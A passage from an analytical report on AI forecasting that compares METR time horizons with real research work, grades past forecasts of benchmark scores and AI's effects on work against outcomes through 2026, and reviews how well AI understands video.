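METR also bases its task times only on human attempts that succeeded. Including the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR used more skilled people for the harder tasks. If it did, the long tasks look shorter than they are, and horizons have grown faster than the chart shows.

### Tidy tasks and real work

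METR's tasks are self-contained, come with clear instructions and have results that a program can check. Naam argues that this makes the charts badly misleading about real work. He estimates that the 80% horizon is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, using data the companies have published on how often AI completes their internal research tasks. Horizons inferred from ECI scores are 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure and 41 times as long as the Google figure.

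His OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for faulty tools and for tasks that were ambiguous or impossible. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also shows that AI's abilities vary widely within a single company. The company's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running and serving models.

METR accepts much of this criticism. It has found that AI does worse on messier tasks, and that results are substantially lower when people judge the work as a whole than when automatic tests score it. Its November update included tasks that require judgment. In one, AI models had to design new evaluations for METR, whose staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America.

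The usual reply is that a fixed gap only delays the date. If real work lags the benchmark by a factor of 33, AI needs five more doublings, which take 20 months at four months each. That delay is long for somebody who expects an automated coder next year, but the expert surveys' forecasts differ by decades.

Naam argues that the gap is growing. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. If the gap is growing, a forecaster can't just add 20 months, because the trend's doubling time is wrong for real work.

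OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check over a slightly longer period. Between March and October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The horizons in the table come from a logistic curve drawn through each month's two rates, with each group of tasks placed at the geometric midpoint of its range (2.8 and 5.7 hours).

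| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's trend, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. These numbers are very rough, since each curve is based on two points and the 80% horizons lie far outside the range of the data. According to iXBT, OpenAI also warns that staff may have changed which tasks they give the models as the models improved. If researchers now give AI harder tasks of the same length, its ability has grown faster than these rates suggest.

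Still, the pattern would explain how Naam and the people he criticizes can both find support in the same company's results. AI has become much better at completing long research tasks some of the time, but apparently not much more dependable on short ones. The right trend to extend depends on the job. A researcher who can recognize a bad result and try again can already benefit from 50% success, but a company that wants to replace the researcher needs reliability much closer to a person's.

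## Past forecasts compared with benchmark results

Many forecasts of AI's benchmark scores have passed their deadlines and can now be checked, unlike forecasts for 2047. Most were too low. Forecasts about AI at work have a more mixed record, and some of the most famous gave dates that were far too early.

### MATH and MMLU

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, offered prize money on the forecasting platform Hypermind for predictions of the best AI scores on four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Two of the benchmarks were MATH, a set of mathematics contest problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions that also appears in Metaculus' "general AI" criteria.

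The best system in 2021 solved 6.9% of MATH. Steinhardt (2022) reports in *AI forecasting one year in* that forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and didn't expect scores above 50% until 2025, but the June 2022 result was 50.3%. In log-odds, the actual rise was 2.6, about four times the 0.67 they predicted. On MMLU, they expected 57.1% and the result was about 68%. Both results were far out in the tails of the forecast distributions, so the forecasts were overconfident as well as too low.

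The forecasts were more accurate for the other two benchmarks. Scores rose somewhat faster than expected on a video benchmark and somewhat more slowly on adversarial CIFAR-10, which tests image classifiers on images altered to fool them.

Part of the MATH error was bad luck. The 50.3% result came out on the day of the deadline, and the previous record was about 7%. If the deadline had been one day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high. But other forecasters also expected much slower progress. Steinhardt had paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, about $2,500 to predict MATH scores in 2026, and they gave only about a one in four chance of a score above 50.3% by then.

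Forecasts improved once people had seen the jump. In July 2022 Steinhardt published predictions for June 2023. According to his *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), MATH scores reached 69.6%, near the middle of his predicted range, and the MMLU result was also well inside the range he gave for it. He ranks himself level with Metaculus and ahead of the other groups he compared, though he was judging his own forecasts on two questions. Hypermind's forecasts for MMLU were again far too low.

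### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute held this tournament in 2022 with 169 superforecasters and experts in various fields. By the time the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes. The table shows the probability each group assigned to the results that AI later achieved. QuALITY is a benchmark that tests understanding of long texts.

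| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

One unlikely outcome wouldn't prove much, since events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. Four in a row look worse, but they aren't independent. An improvement that raises a model's MATH score will probably also help it at the Olympiad, so the four outcomes are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones.

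Some superforecasters seem to have been slow to notice new results. Steinhardt reports that in the first round, around July 2022, they gave only a 5% chance that MATH scores would exceed 55% in 2024, although a system had just reached 50%.

The same groups were much too optimistic about climate technology, so general caution about technology can't explain these errors. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

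### AI Digest's survey for 2025

Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked its readers and followers for forecasts and received 421 usable responses. The respondents expected unusually fast progress, and half expected HLMI by 2030. The results in the table come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

| Question | Record given to respondents | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome | Error |
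|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (1 = human reference solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.03 too low |
| SWE-bench Verified, software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 7 points too high |
| Cybench, computer-security contests | 35% | 62% | 82% | 20 points too low |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 13 points too low |
| FrontierMath, research-level mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 1 point too low |
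| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | $14.4 billion too low |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 1.4 points too high |

These forecasts were much more accurate than the earlier benchmark forecasts, but some respondents had seen a relevant result before answering. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported a much higher FrontierMath score, which the organizers put at about 24%. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) notes that this score already exceeded the median that earlier respondents had given for the end of 2025. The accurate 40% figure therefore combines forecasts that proved too low within weeks with forecasts from people who knew about the o3 score.

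Outdated information made other forecasts worse. The organizers told respondents that the Cybench record was 35%, unaware that the US AI Safety Institute had measured 45%. The revenue question used an OpenAI figure from August 2024 instead of the correct total for the end of that year, which was about $6.4 billion. The median respondent expected revenue to grow by a factor of 3.4, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting point. The old figure therefore explains roughly 40% of the error.

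The survey also shows that forecasts of anything other than test results can be hard to score. Respondents gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from "medium" to "high". OpenAI replaced its rating system during the year, and Binksmith and colleagues expected to leave the question unresolved. Epoch AI later counted it as a Yes.

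### LEAP's benchmark questions

The experts on LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel, were chosen more carefully than the respondents to AI Digest's survey, but their forecasts of benchmark results haven't been more accurate so far.

Murphy and colleagues asked the panel in 2025 to forecast the best FrontierMath score by 2030. The median expert answered 75% and the median member of the public 50%. Only 23% of the experts gave a median forecast of 90% or more. Benjamin Todd, who joined the panel that August, reports that AI had reached 94% by September 2026. Todd (2026) grades his own forecasts along with everyone else's in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, so he has an interest in the result. He does admit to large errors, including a forecast of 32% on FrontierMath for the end of 2026.

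Other groups had forecast the same benchmark, with very different results.

| Forecaster | Forecast made | Target date | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest respondents | December 2024–January 2025 | End of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| 15 Metaculus forecasters | By February 2025 | End of 2025 | 65.7% | 40.7% |
| Todd | From August 2025 | End of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Median LEAP expert | 2025 | 2030 | 75% | 94% by September 2026 |

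The forecast in Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024) was 25 points too high, so benchmark forecasts can also overestimate AI progress. However, very few people contributed to it.

The outcomes in the table probably refer to different sets of problems. The original FrontierMath had 300 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 50 much harder ones in Tier 4, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. LEAP's question covered only Tiers 1–3. On 12 June 2026, Epoch released a second version with 295 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 43 in Tier 4. Epoch had addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

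Epoch AI had previously known of uncorrected errors in only 2% of FrontierMath problems and used 10% as a cautious estimate. Its *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* found that models had collectively solved 57% of the problems at least once. Some of the other 43% may have looked out of reach only because the answer key was wrong. If every error had made a correct answer count as a failure, no system could have scored above about 58% on the old version, and the experts' forecast of 75% would have been impossible. Some of the errors were probably less serious, but part of the rise from 40% to 94% in nine months may still come from better marking. The panel's forecast was much too low either way, but exactly how much too low is uncertain.

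In a survey that ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025, the median LEAP expert predicted that the best AI score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. This matched the 2030 forecast about five years early.

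However, the hard set had only 15 problems, as a reader of that post points out, and GPT-5.2 solved five (33%). Two correct answers would have matched the forecast for 2026 almost exactly, so the forecast was off by three problems. The reader adds that the best earlier models had each solved only one problem, but together had solved three different ones, which makes the advance look smaller. Todd instead gives 53% for the end of 2025. The benchmark's problems change over time, so he may be using a different set or difficulty level, and the two figures shouldn't go on one trend line.

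The panel's forecast of METR's 80% time horizon ran into trouble even sooner. When Wave 8 opened in April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours, and panelists predicted the longest horizon by the end of the year. The experts' median was 3.4 hours, the superforecasters' 3.5 and the public's 3. On 8 May, with three days of the survey left, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. That was 18 minutes short of the experts' forecast with more than seven months to go. (Naam's figure of four hours for Mythos Preview would already exceed it.)

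Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of December requires a doubling about every seven months. This is METR's original trend, which had looked too slow since 2024. A doubling every four months would have given about 6.4 hours, close to the 6 hours Todd predicted. The experts seem to have extended the wrong trend, though the final score won't be known until the year ends.

The experts' longer forecast assumed an even sharper slowdown. The median expert expected an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030. Reaching that from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 would take only 1.2 doublings, yet the experts allowed at least three years. The median superforecaster expected it by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037. Superforecasters had been more pessimistic than the experts in the 2022 tournament, but by 2026 they expected faster progress on this benchmark.

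### An open problem in mathematics

The largest apparent error so far is in mathematics. According to Todd, researchers in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a long-standing open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. The date in the 2023 survey was 2050, so the forecast moved about four years later if the two figures come from the same method. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow.

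If the proof is correct, the median forecast was about 28 years too late. As of 24 October 2026, nobody had formally validated the proof, and Todd writes that validation could take several years. The prize rules also require at least two years between publication and an award, and the only award so far came more than seven years after publication.

AI Impacts' milestone doesn't depend on the prize, so solving a different problem could satisfy it even if this proof fails. Todd says AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October, but that claim also comes largely from OpenAI, and a problem can stay open for years without being comparable to Navier–Stokes.

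LEAP's panel came closer but still thought an early solution unlikely. The median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium problem by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The experts disagreed a great deal. For 2040, a quarter gave less than about 30% and another quarter gave more than about 81%.

Many forecasters who gave low probabilities thought that language models recombine known techniques and that the Millennium problems need new concepts. Some noted that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven in 25 years. Others gave low probabilities for 2027 and 2030 because verification takes so long, so they may still have expected a proof soon. Forecasters who gave high probabilities often cited Google DeepMind's chief executive, who had said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems. Skeptics tended to dismiss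 such statements because companies have an interest in making them, which is normally sensible but may have led them to the wrong answer here.

Todd himself gave a 7% chance by December 2027. He says he expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and having new insights. He credits Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who predicted the breakthrough. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

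Nobody seems to have graded AI Impacts' full list of 39 milestones, but the evidence for a few tasks nearly matches their wording.

| Milestone | 2023 median date | Closest evidence | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune a language model without help | 2028 | By the end of 2025, AI beat the human reference score on RE-Bench, whose seven tasks include fine-tuning GPT-2 | Probably, by 2025 |
| Find and patch a security flaw | By 2033 | AI scored 82% on Cybench in 2025, but those tasks involve finding and exploiting flaws | Partly shown |
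| Prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish | 2045 | AI systems proved many specialised theorems in 2026 | Disputed |
| Solve a long-standing mathematical problem | 2050 | OpenAI's claim of September 2026 | Claimed, unverified |

The RE-Bench result covers only five of the seven tasks, so it doesn't directly test the first milestone. On the theorems, the blog Planned Obsolescence had predicted in January 2026 that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. The blog's *Hurtling through 2026* explains that its author at first decided this prediction had failed, then found the matter "a bit more ambiguous".

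These four tasks favor the view that researchers' forecasts were too late, because people notice a milestone when AI reaches it early. A fair score would also include tasks that AI hasn't managed, such as wiring a house, but most of the median dates forecast for those tasks haven't arrived yet.

### Forecasts that were too early

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that people should "stop training radiologists now" because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Between 2014 and 2023 the number of American radiologists rose by 17.3%, from 30,723 to 36,024, and there is still a shortage. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) therefore marks the forecast as missed.

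That verdict on the advice is fair, but the number of radiologists doesn't show whether software could read scans better than they could by 2021. Radiologists also talk to patients and other doctors, perform procedures and take responsibility for a diagnosis, so a hospital could need as many of them as before even if a program read scans better. Hinton went directly from a forecast about one task to a conclusion about the whole occupation, whereas AI Impacts' respondents seem to expect a much longer gap between the two.

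The AI Forecast Ledger also lists three technology executives' forecasts for 2025 as missed. Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI to write 90% of code, Sam Altman of OpenAI expected agents to join the workforce, and Elon Musk expected an AI smarter than any human by the end of the year. The first two are hard to score precisely because Amodei's depends on whose code counts, and "join the workforce" could mean anything from a few pilot projects to mass hiring.

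Todd judges company leaders less harshly. His rule of thumb is that what they expected within six months took six to 18 months. On that view, they were right about the direction but up to a year too early. That error is small compared with the decades at stake in AGI forecasts, but it is large for a business that hires fewer people because it expects agents to arrive this year.

The AI 2027 scenario, published in April 2025, is easier to grade because it contains many dated predictions. Its authors estimate that events have since moved at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. At that pace, the 18 months to October 2026 covered about 13 to 16 months of the scenario, a delay of two to five months. If the pace holds, the delay will grow, and an event that the scenario placed in April 2027 would happen between about July 2027 and February 2028.

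Progress was ahead of the AI 2027 scenario on some measures and behind it on others. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion in 2025, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025 instead of June, and AI was speeding up research by less than predicted. The report attributes this last error mainly to a new estimate of how much AI was already helping in early 2025. By September 2026, Anthropic's revenue was around $65 billion a year, according to Todd, compared with the $38 billion in the scenario for the largest AI company.

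A slower pace than AI 2027 described also does not mean that its authors' median dates have moved later. The scenario showed the course of events they considered most likely. Their forecast had a long right tail, so the most likely date was earlier than the median, and they thought events would probably happen later than in the scenario.

### Benchmarks, work and the choice of questions

Different people made the forecasts that underestimated what AI can do and the ones that overestimated how soon it would change work. Most of the benchmark forecasts came from panels and tournaments, while the failed claims about work came from Hinton and a few executives. The contrast may therefore partly reflect a difference between cautious and bold forecasters rather than a general tendency.

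Panels that forecast AI's use didn't consistently overestimate it. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would together earn $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but they had reached $100 billion by July. According to Todd, most forecasters also correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

He adds that most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. This is another apparent underestimate, but it may be due to the baseline of 2% for late 2024 that LEAP's panelists had seen. Murphy and colleagues note that a later version of the source puts the late-2024 share at about 4.1%. If the panelists simply expected the share to double, they would have forecast about 8% from the later baseline, which is above the actual 5.7%.

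The most famous failed forecasts are also a poor sample. The AI Forecast Ledger collects what it calls the loudest public predictions, and a prediction usually has to be extreme to get that much attention. Only five of its 11 forecasts had been judged by September 2026. Four were wrong, and the one correct forecast was Eliezer Yudkowsky's bet that AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025, an outcome that participants in the 2022 tournament had considered very unlikely.

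Forecasts for a new benchmark can usually be too low by much more than they can be too high, because researchers tend to build benchmarks that current systems do badly on, and a record score can't go down. A forecast of 12.7% from a record of 6.9% can be at most 5.8 points too high, but it can be 87 points too low. Large underestimates are therefore more likely than large overestimates, even among well-calibrated forecasters. This doesn't explain why the forecasters' medians were too low so often, since a good median should be too high about half the time.

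Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would continue, so he often chose a number halfway between the fast and slow trends, but the fast one continued. He also measured progress from low scores in percentage points instead of log-odds. He says his forecasts improved after he corrected both mistakes at the end of 2025.

Extending the current trend might have helped other forecasters too. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters couldn't beat an algorithm that did only this. However, the Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the 38 questions were about quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that didn't happen, which favor such a rule. The rule wouldn't have predicted the jump from 7% to 50% on the MATH benchmark.

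Companies can also optimize their models for a benchmark in a way that they can't for the economy. Some AI Digest respondents gave high forecasts for SWE-bench Verified for this reason. Binksmith and colleagues report that OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath and had access to most of the problems and solutions. That access is a reason to give more weight to results on problems that no company has seen, though it isn't evidence of cheating.

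### From next year's score to the date of AGI

There is only weak evidence for putting more trust in the AGI dates of people who are consistently better at forecasting AI benchmarks. In AI Digest's survey, respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later. But Epoch AI found that the two groups were about equally accurate. Those with later dates did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

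Similarly, in the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the 38 short-range questions had almost no correlation with the risk of global catastrophe they expected by 2100. Only some of those questions were about AI, so this doesn't test whether skill at AI forecasting in particular carries over.

People who expect similar benchmark results can still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive. Epoch gives the example of Eli Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, and Ege Erdil, who expects AGI to take several decades. According to Epoch, a crucial difference between them is how strongly they think benchmark progress indicates progress towards HLMI. Even a perfect forecast of next year's FrontierMath score therefore wouldn't resolve their disagreement.

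Benchmark results are still a reason to move some AGI dates earlier. A forecaster who chose 2050 partly because they expected AI to need until 2030 to reach 75% on FrontierMath should now move that date earlier. There is much less reason to change the date if they chose it because they think reliability, physical work or learning on the job will take decades. LEAP's median doesn't show how many panelists are in each group.

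A more direct test will come in 2030, when the tournament resolves a question on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom has said that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

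## Video understanding, expected and measured

Forecasters most underestimated progress on benchmarks that test mathematics, programming and exam knowledge. Video understanding is plausibly a skill that human-level AI needs and that lags behind these. AI systems still do much worse than people on the hardest recent video tests, but there is little evidence on whether they have also improved at video more slowly than anyone expected.

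### What a system has to do

To understand a ten-minute video of a woman repairing a bicycle, a system has to recognise the wheel, the chain and the spanner, and work out that the spanner on the bench is the one she was holding a minute ago. It has to work out the order of events, such as whether the chain came off before the wheel, and infer causes, such as that the wheel wobbles because she left a nut loose. It also needs some sense of how objects behave, including that a nut still exists after it rolls behind the toolbox. In a three-hour video, the system also has to find the few seconds in which the nut came loose.

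*Video-MME-v2* (2026), which introduced a benchmark of the same name in April, sorts video understanding skills into three levels. The first covers recognizing things, counting them and matching sound to picture. The second covers movement, order and cause, and the third covers plots, social behavior and physical reasoning. The Video-MME Team argues that many failures at the third level begin at the lower levels. For example, a system that doesn't notice a loose nut can't explain the wobble it causes, however well it reasons.

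### The cost of an hour

Language models divide their input into small units called tokens, and video uses a lot of them. Google's Gemini models normally look at one frame per second. Google's earlier documentation, quoted in *How does Gemini process videos?*, gives 258 tokens for each frame and 32 for each second of sound, or about 300 per second with timestamps and other metadata. An hour of video therefore takes:

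300 × 3,600 = 1,080,000 tokens

That is slightly too much for a model that can take in a million tokens at once. Newer models need fewer tokens by default. Google's *Media resolution* lists 70 per frame for Gemini 3, or 280 at the high setting. The table's totals include 32 tokens per second for sound, on the assumption that this rate has not changed.

| How the model samples the video | Tokens per hour |
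|---|---|
| Older rate, one frame per second | 1.08 million |
| Gemini 3 default, one frame per second | 0.37 million |
| Gemini 3 high detail, one frame per second | 1.12 million |
| Gemini 3 default, all 24 frames per second of a film | 6.2 million |

Processing every frame takes so much compute that video systems sample frames instead and can miss what happens between those frames. At one frame per second, an event that lasts a fifth of a second has a one in five chance of appearing in any of the sampled frames.

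Many open models are worse off because they take a fixed number of frames however long the video is. The average video in the new benchmark lasts 10.4 minutes. If a model takes 64 frames, they are about ten seconds apart, and the chance that any of them shows a three-second event is roughly 30%. In an hour-long video, the frames would be 56 seconds apart.

Giving a model more frames from each video can improve its score substantially. When the Video-MME Team raised the limit from 64 frames to 512, the largest model in Qwen3.5, a Chinese family of open models, went from 30.6 to 39.1. But two smaller Qwen3.5 models scored slightly lower with more frames, so frame sampling isn't the only thing limiting performance.

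On 1 September 2026, Google let three Gemini models choose which parts of a video to examine. Agentpedia (2026) reports Google's claim that this uses up to 88% fewer tokens and improves accuracy by up to 7%. TechDevNotes (2026) explains that the model loads only the transcript, frames and audio it needs, so the fixed rate per second no longer applies. PPC Land's *Google cuts Gemini video analysis tokens* notes that the largest saving and the largest gain in accuracy come from different benchmarks. A model that skips most of a video can also miss an event it had no reason to look for.

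### What researchers expected

AI Impacts has included a video milestone in its surveys since 2016. Given a short video of a scene, a system must build a 3D model good enough to produce a realistic video of the same scene from a substantially different angle. The questionnaire's example is using a video of one walk through a house to produce a video of a walk along a very different path.

In 2023, respondents as a group gave this at least even odds of being feasible by 2033. The date from the 2022 survey was in the mid-2030s or earlier, judging by Grace and colleagues' chart comparing the two surveys. Neither date has passed, so it's too early to say the milestone is late.

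The milestone is also a poor test of understanding, because a program could reconstruct every room of the house without being able to explain why the person filming went upstairs. Two other tasks on the list involve video less directly. One is to beat the best players of the strategy game StarCraft II at least half the time, given a video of the screen. The other is to learn to translate speech in a new language from subtitled films. Respondents expected both within ten years.

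They were more cautious about a physics-related task, working out the equations that govern a virtual world, and put it at 2035. That task requires much more than an everyday sense of how objects move, since most people who can catch a ball couldn't write down the equations for its flight.

The video forecast in Jacob Steinhardt's contest, which came due in June 2022, was slightly too low.

### Questions that need no video

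A high score on a video benchmark can overstate what a system understands, because some questions are easy to answer without watching. If the question is "Why does the chef put on gloves?" and one of the options mentions chopping chilies, a system may guess correctly from the text alone.

Researchers can measure how much a video benchmark depends on the videos by giving a system only the questions. They can also add a single frame, which shows how many questions need a picture but no sense of time. In a hypothetical case, a system scores 70% with the whole video, 60% with one frame and 50% with only the text. The rest of the video adds only ten points, so a headline of "70% on video understanding" would be misleading.

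The Video-MME Team gave Gemini 3 Pro its benchmark questions without the videos and removed those the model could answer. This test can't identify questions that a model could answer from a single frame. The team also gave every question eight options, so a random guess is right only 12.5% of the time.

*How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) describes a stricter method from Krojer and colleagues. They ask the same question about two very similar videos, chosen so that the correct answers are opposite. A system has to get both right to pass. A system that ignores the video gives the same answer twice and always fails, while one that guesses at random for each video passes a quarter of the time.

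### General video

Gemini 3 Pro was the best of the systems that the Video-MME Team tested, and it was far behind people.

| | Correct answers | Group score |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts, with sound | 94.9% | 90.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with sound | 66.1% | 49.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, without sound | 56.8% | 38.2 |
| GPT-5, with subtitles | 55.6% | 37.0 |
| Random guessing | 12.5% | About 4 |

The group score is the benchmark's main result. Each of the 800 videos has four related questions. In some groups, the questions test one skill in different ways, and a system with N correct answers scores (N/4)², so three out of four gives 56% instead of 75%. In the other groups, the questions form a chain of reasoning, and correct answers after the first mistake don't count.

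The Video-MME Team says that ordinary accuracy substantially overestimates what models can do, and that the lower group scores show a lack of consistency. For the first kind of group, we can check how much of the drop comes from squaring alone. If a system answers each question correctly with probability p, independently of the others, its expected score is:

p² + p(1 − p)/4

If correct answers were scattered at random, Gemini 3 Pro's overall accuracy of 66.1% would give a group score of about 49, and the model scored 50.8. The same calculation gives 91 for the human experts, who scored 91.7. Both scores are close to the expected values, so the group score adds little to overall accuracy. Models are much less accurate than people, but these figures don't show any inconsistency beyond what their lower accuracy would produce.

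The gap in accuracy is probably a little too large as well. The human score comes from the reviewers who checked and helped correct the questions, so they had a chance to fix anything they found unclear. The annotators also tested draft questions on leading models, including Gemini 3 Pro, and revised those that had shortcuts or weak wrong answers. Both steps improve the questions but also favor the humans. They are unlikely to explain most of the 29-point difference.

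Sound accounts for nine points of Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy. The paper gives no human result for silent video, so it isn't clear whether people would lose as much. Sound also complicates the argument that errors build up from one level to the next. With sound, the model's group scores fall over the three levels, from 64.0 to 50.0 to 40.6. Without sound, they are 43.2, 45.4 and 30.2, so the second level is no harder for the model than the first. This may be because the first level includes matching sound to picture, which is hardly possible without sound.

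Models also seem to reason better about words than about pictures. Letting one Qwen3.5 model think longer before answering raised its group score by 5.8 points with subtitles but only 3.8 without them. Another model, KimiVL, scored 3.3 points lower in both cases.

Scores are much higher on the original Video-MME benchmark. *WeMM-Video* (November 2026) reports 86.4% for Gemini 3 Flash on that benchmark and 55.6% on the new one. It also reports that the model scored 86.9% on Video-MMMU, another test of reasoning about video, but only 31.5% on Video-MME-Logical.

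The 55.6% reported in November is almost certainly ordinary accuracy, so it should not be read as progress over the group score of 42.5 that the Video-MME Team gave the same model in April. Qwen3-Omni, which appears in both papers, scored 29.7 in November, close to its earlier accuracy of 27.0% without sound and far above its group score of 17.1 with subtitles. Gemini 3 Flash's 55.6% falls between its April accuracies of 52.4% without sound and 61.1% with it, so its performance has not changed much, as one would expect of the same model.

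### Hour-long video

Nearly all the videos in the new benchmark are shorter than 20 minutes, so it doesn't test whether a system can find a brief moment in hours of footage. On 1H-VideoQA, a benchmark of questions about hour-long videos, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored roughly 90% when it could choose what to look at, and each question cost about ten cents. PPC Land reports these figures from a chart by Google, which was promoting the feature at the time.

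This score is high, but we can't tell whether it is human-level without a human score on the same questions. Human scores also depend on the rules of the test. For *MMOU* (2026), another benchmark of long videos, five graduate students answered the questions and could pause and rewind as often as they liked. They would presumably have scored lower after a single viewing. Allowing people to rewind seems fairer when comparing them with a model that can also go back to any part of the video.

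### Intuitive physics

Intuitive physics is the everyday knowledge of how objects behave that makes a baby surprised when a toy vanishes. Psychologists study it by showing infants possible and impossible events and measuring which they look at longer. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) explains how AI researchers have adapted this method. They have a model predict what comes next in a video, then measure how far each frame differs from the prediction. A model that has learned how objects behave should make larger errors on the impossible video.

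Bordes and colleagues used this approach in *IntPhys 2* (2025), which tests four principles:

- permanence: an object continues to exist when something hides it;
- immutability: it doesn't change its shape or color for no reason;
- continuity: it doesn't jump from one place to another;
- solidity: it doesn't pass through other objects.

Most of the models tested performed at chance (50%), while people were almost perfect. The gap is much wider than on general video, and small children can do this task. A system that describes a cooking video fluently may still fail to detect a pan passing through the table.

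This result comes from harder videos than those in the original *IntPhys* (2018), with moving cameras, changing shadows and more natural obstructions, so the two results don't belong on one trend line. The best system in 2018 was already above chance, though well below humans, so a direct comparison would seem to show no progress. The newer result is also from the summer of 2025, and several generations of models have come out since then, so it doesn't show how the best systems of late 2026 would do.

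### Has video held AI back?

AI still does much worse than people at understanding video, which puts video behind mathematics and code. By September 2026, AI had reached 94% on FrontierMath, whose problems almost nobody could solve. In April, the best model tested on general video answered 66% of the questions correctly, compared with 95% for people.

It is harder to say whether video understanding has improved more slowly than coding. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, the best score rose from 55% to 80.9% during 2025, according to Epoch AI. Video has no comparable series because researchers replaced the old benchmark as it approached saturation, and the new one has existed only since April. The old benchmark's high scores suggest fast progress on easier questions, some of which models may have been able to answer without the video.

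In log-odds, the best model was 2.26 behind the human experts on general video, and the best SWE-bench score rose by 1.24 in 2025. If video accuracy improved at that rate, it would reach the human level in roughly two years or a little less, by early 2028. At half that rate, it would take until late 2029. Nobody knows the true rate, and intuitive physics could take longer, but a delay of this size is small compared with the differences between AGI forecasts.

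The gap has probably narrowed in 2026, although the evidence is patchy. Long videos now take much less computation to process, and Google's result on hour-long video is strong. On the new general benchmark, a mid-sized Qwen3.5 model scored 32.6% in April and a Qwen3.6 model of the same size scored 45.3% in November, apparently both without sound. Part of that gain comes from differences in testing, since another, unchanged Qwen model's score rose by nearly six points between the two papers. The April results also predate Gemini 4, so the best score today may well be higher. The 2025 results on intuitive physics don't settle whether the gap has narrowed there.

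None of the forecasts described so far includes video as a reason for a later AGI date. Some of the researchers who answered the HLMI question may have considered it, but they weren't asked for their reasons. If models' trouble with video made some of them more cautious, other developments outweighed it. The median HLMI date moved much earlier between the 2022 and 2024 surveys, although most models tested in 2025 still couldn't tell a possible event from an impossible one.

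## Memory and learning from experience, expected and measured

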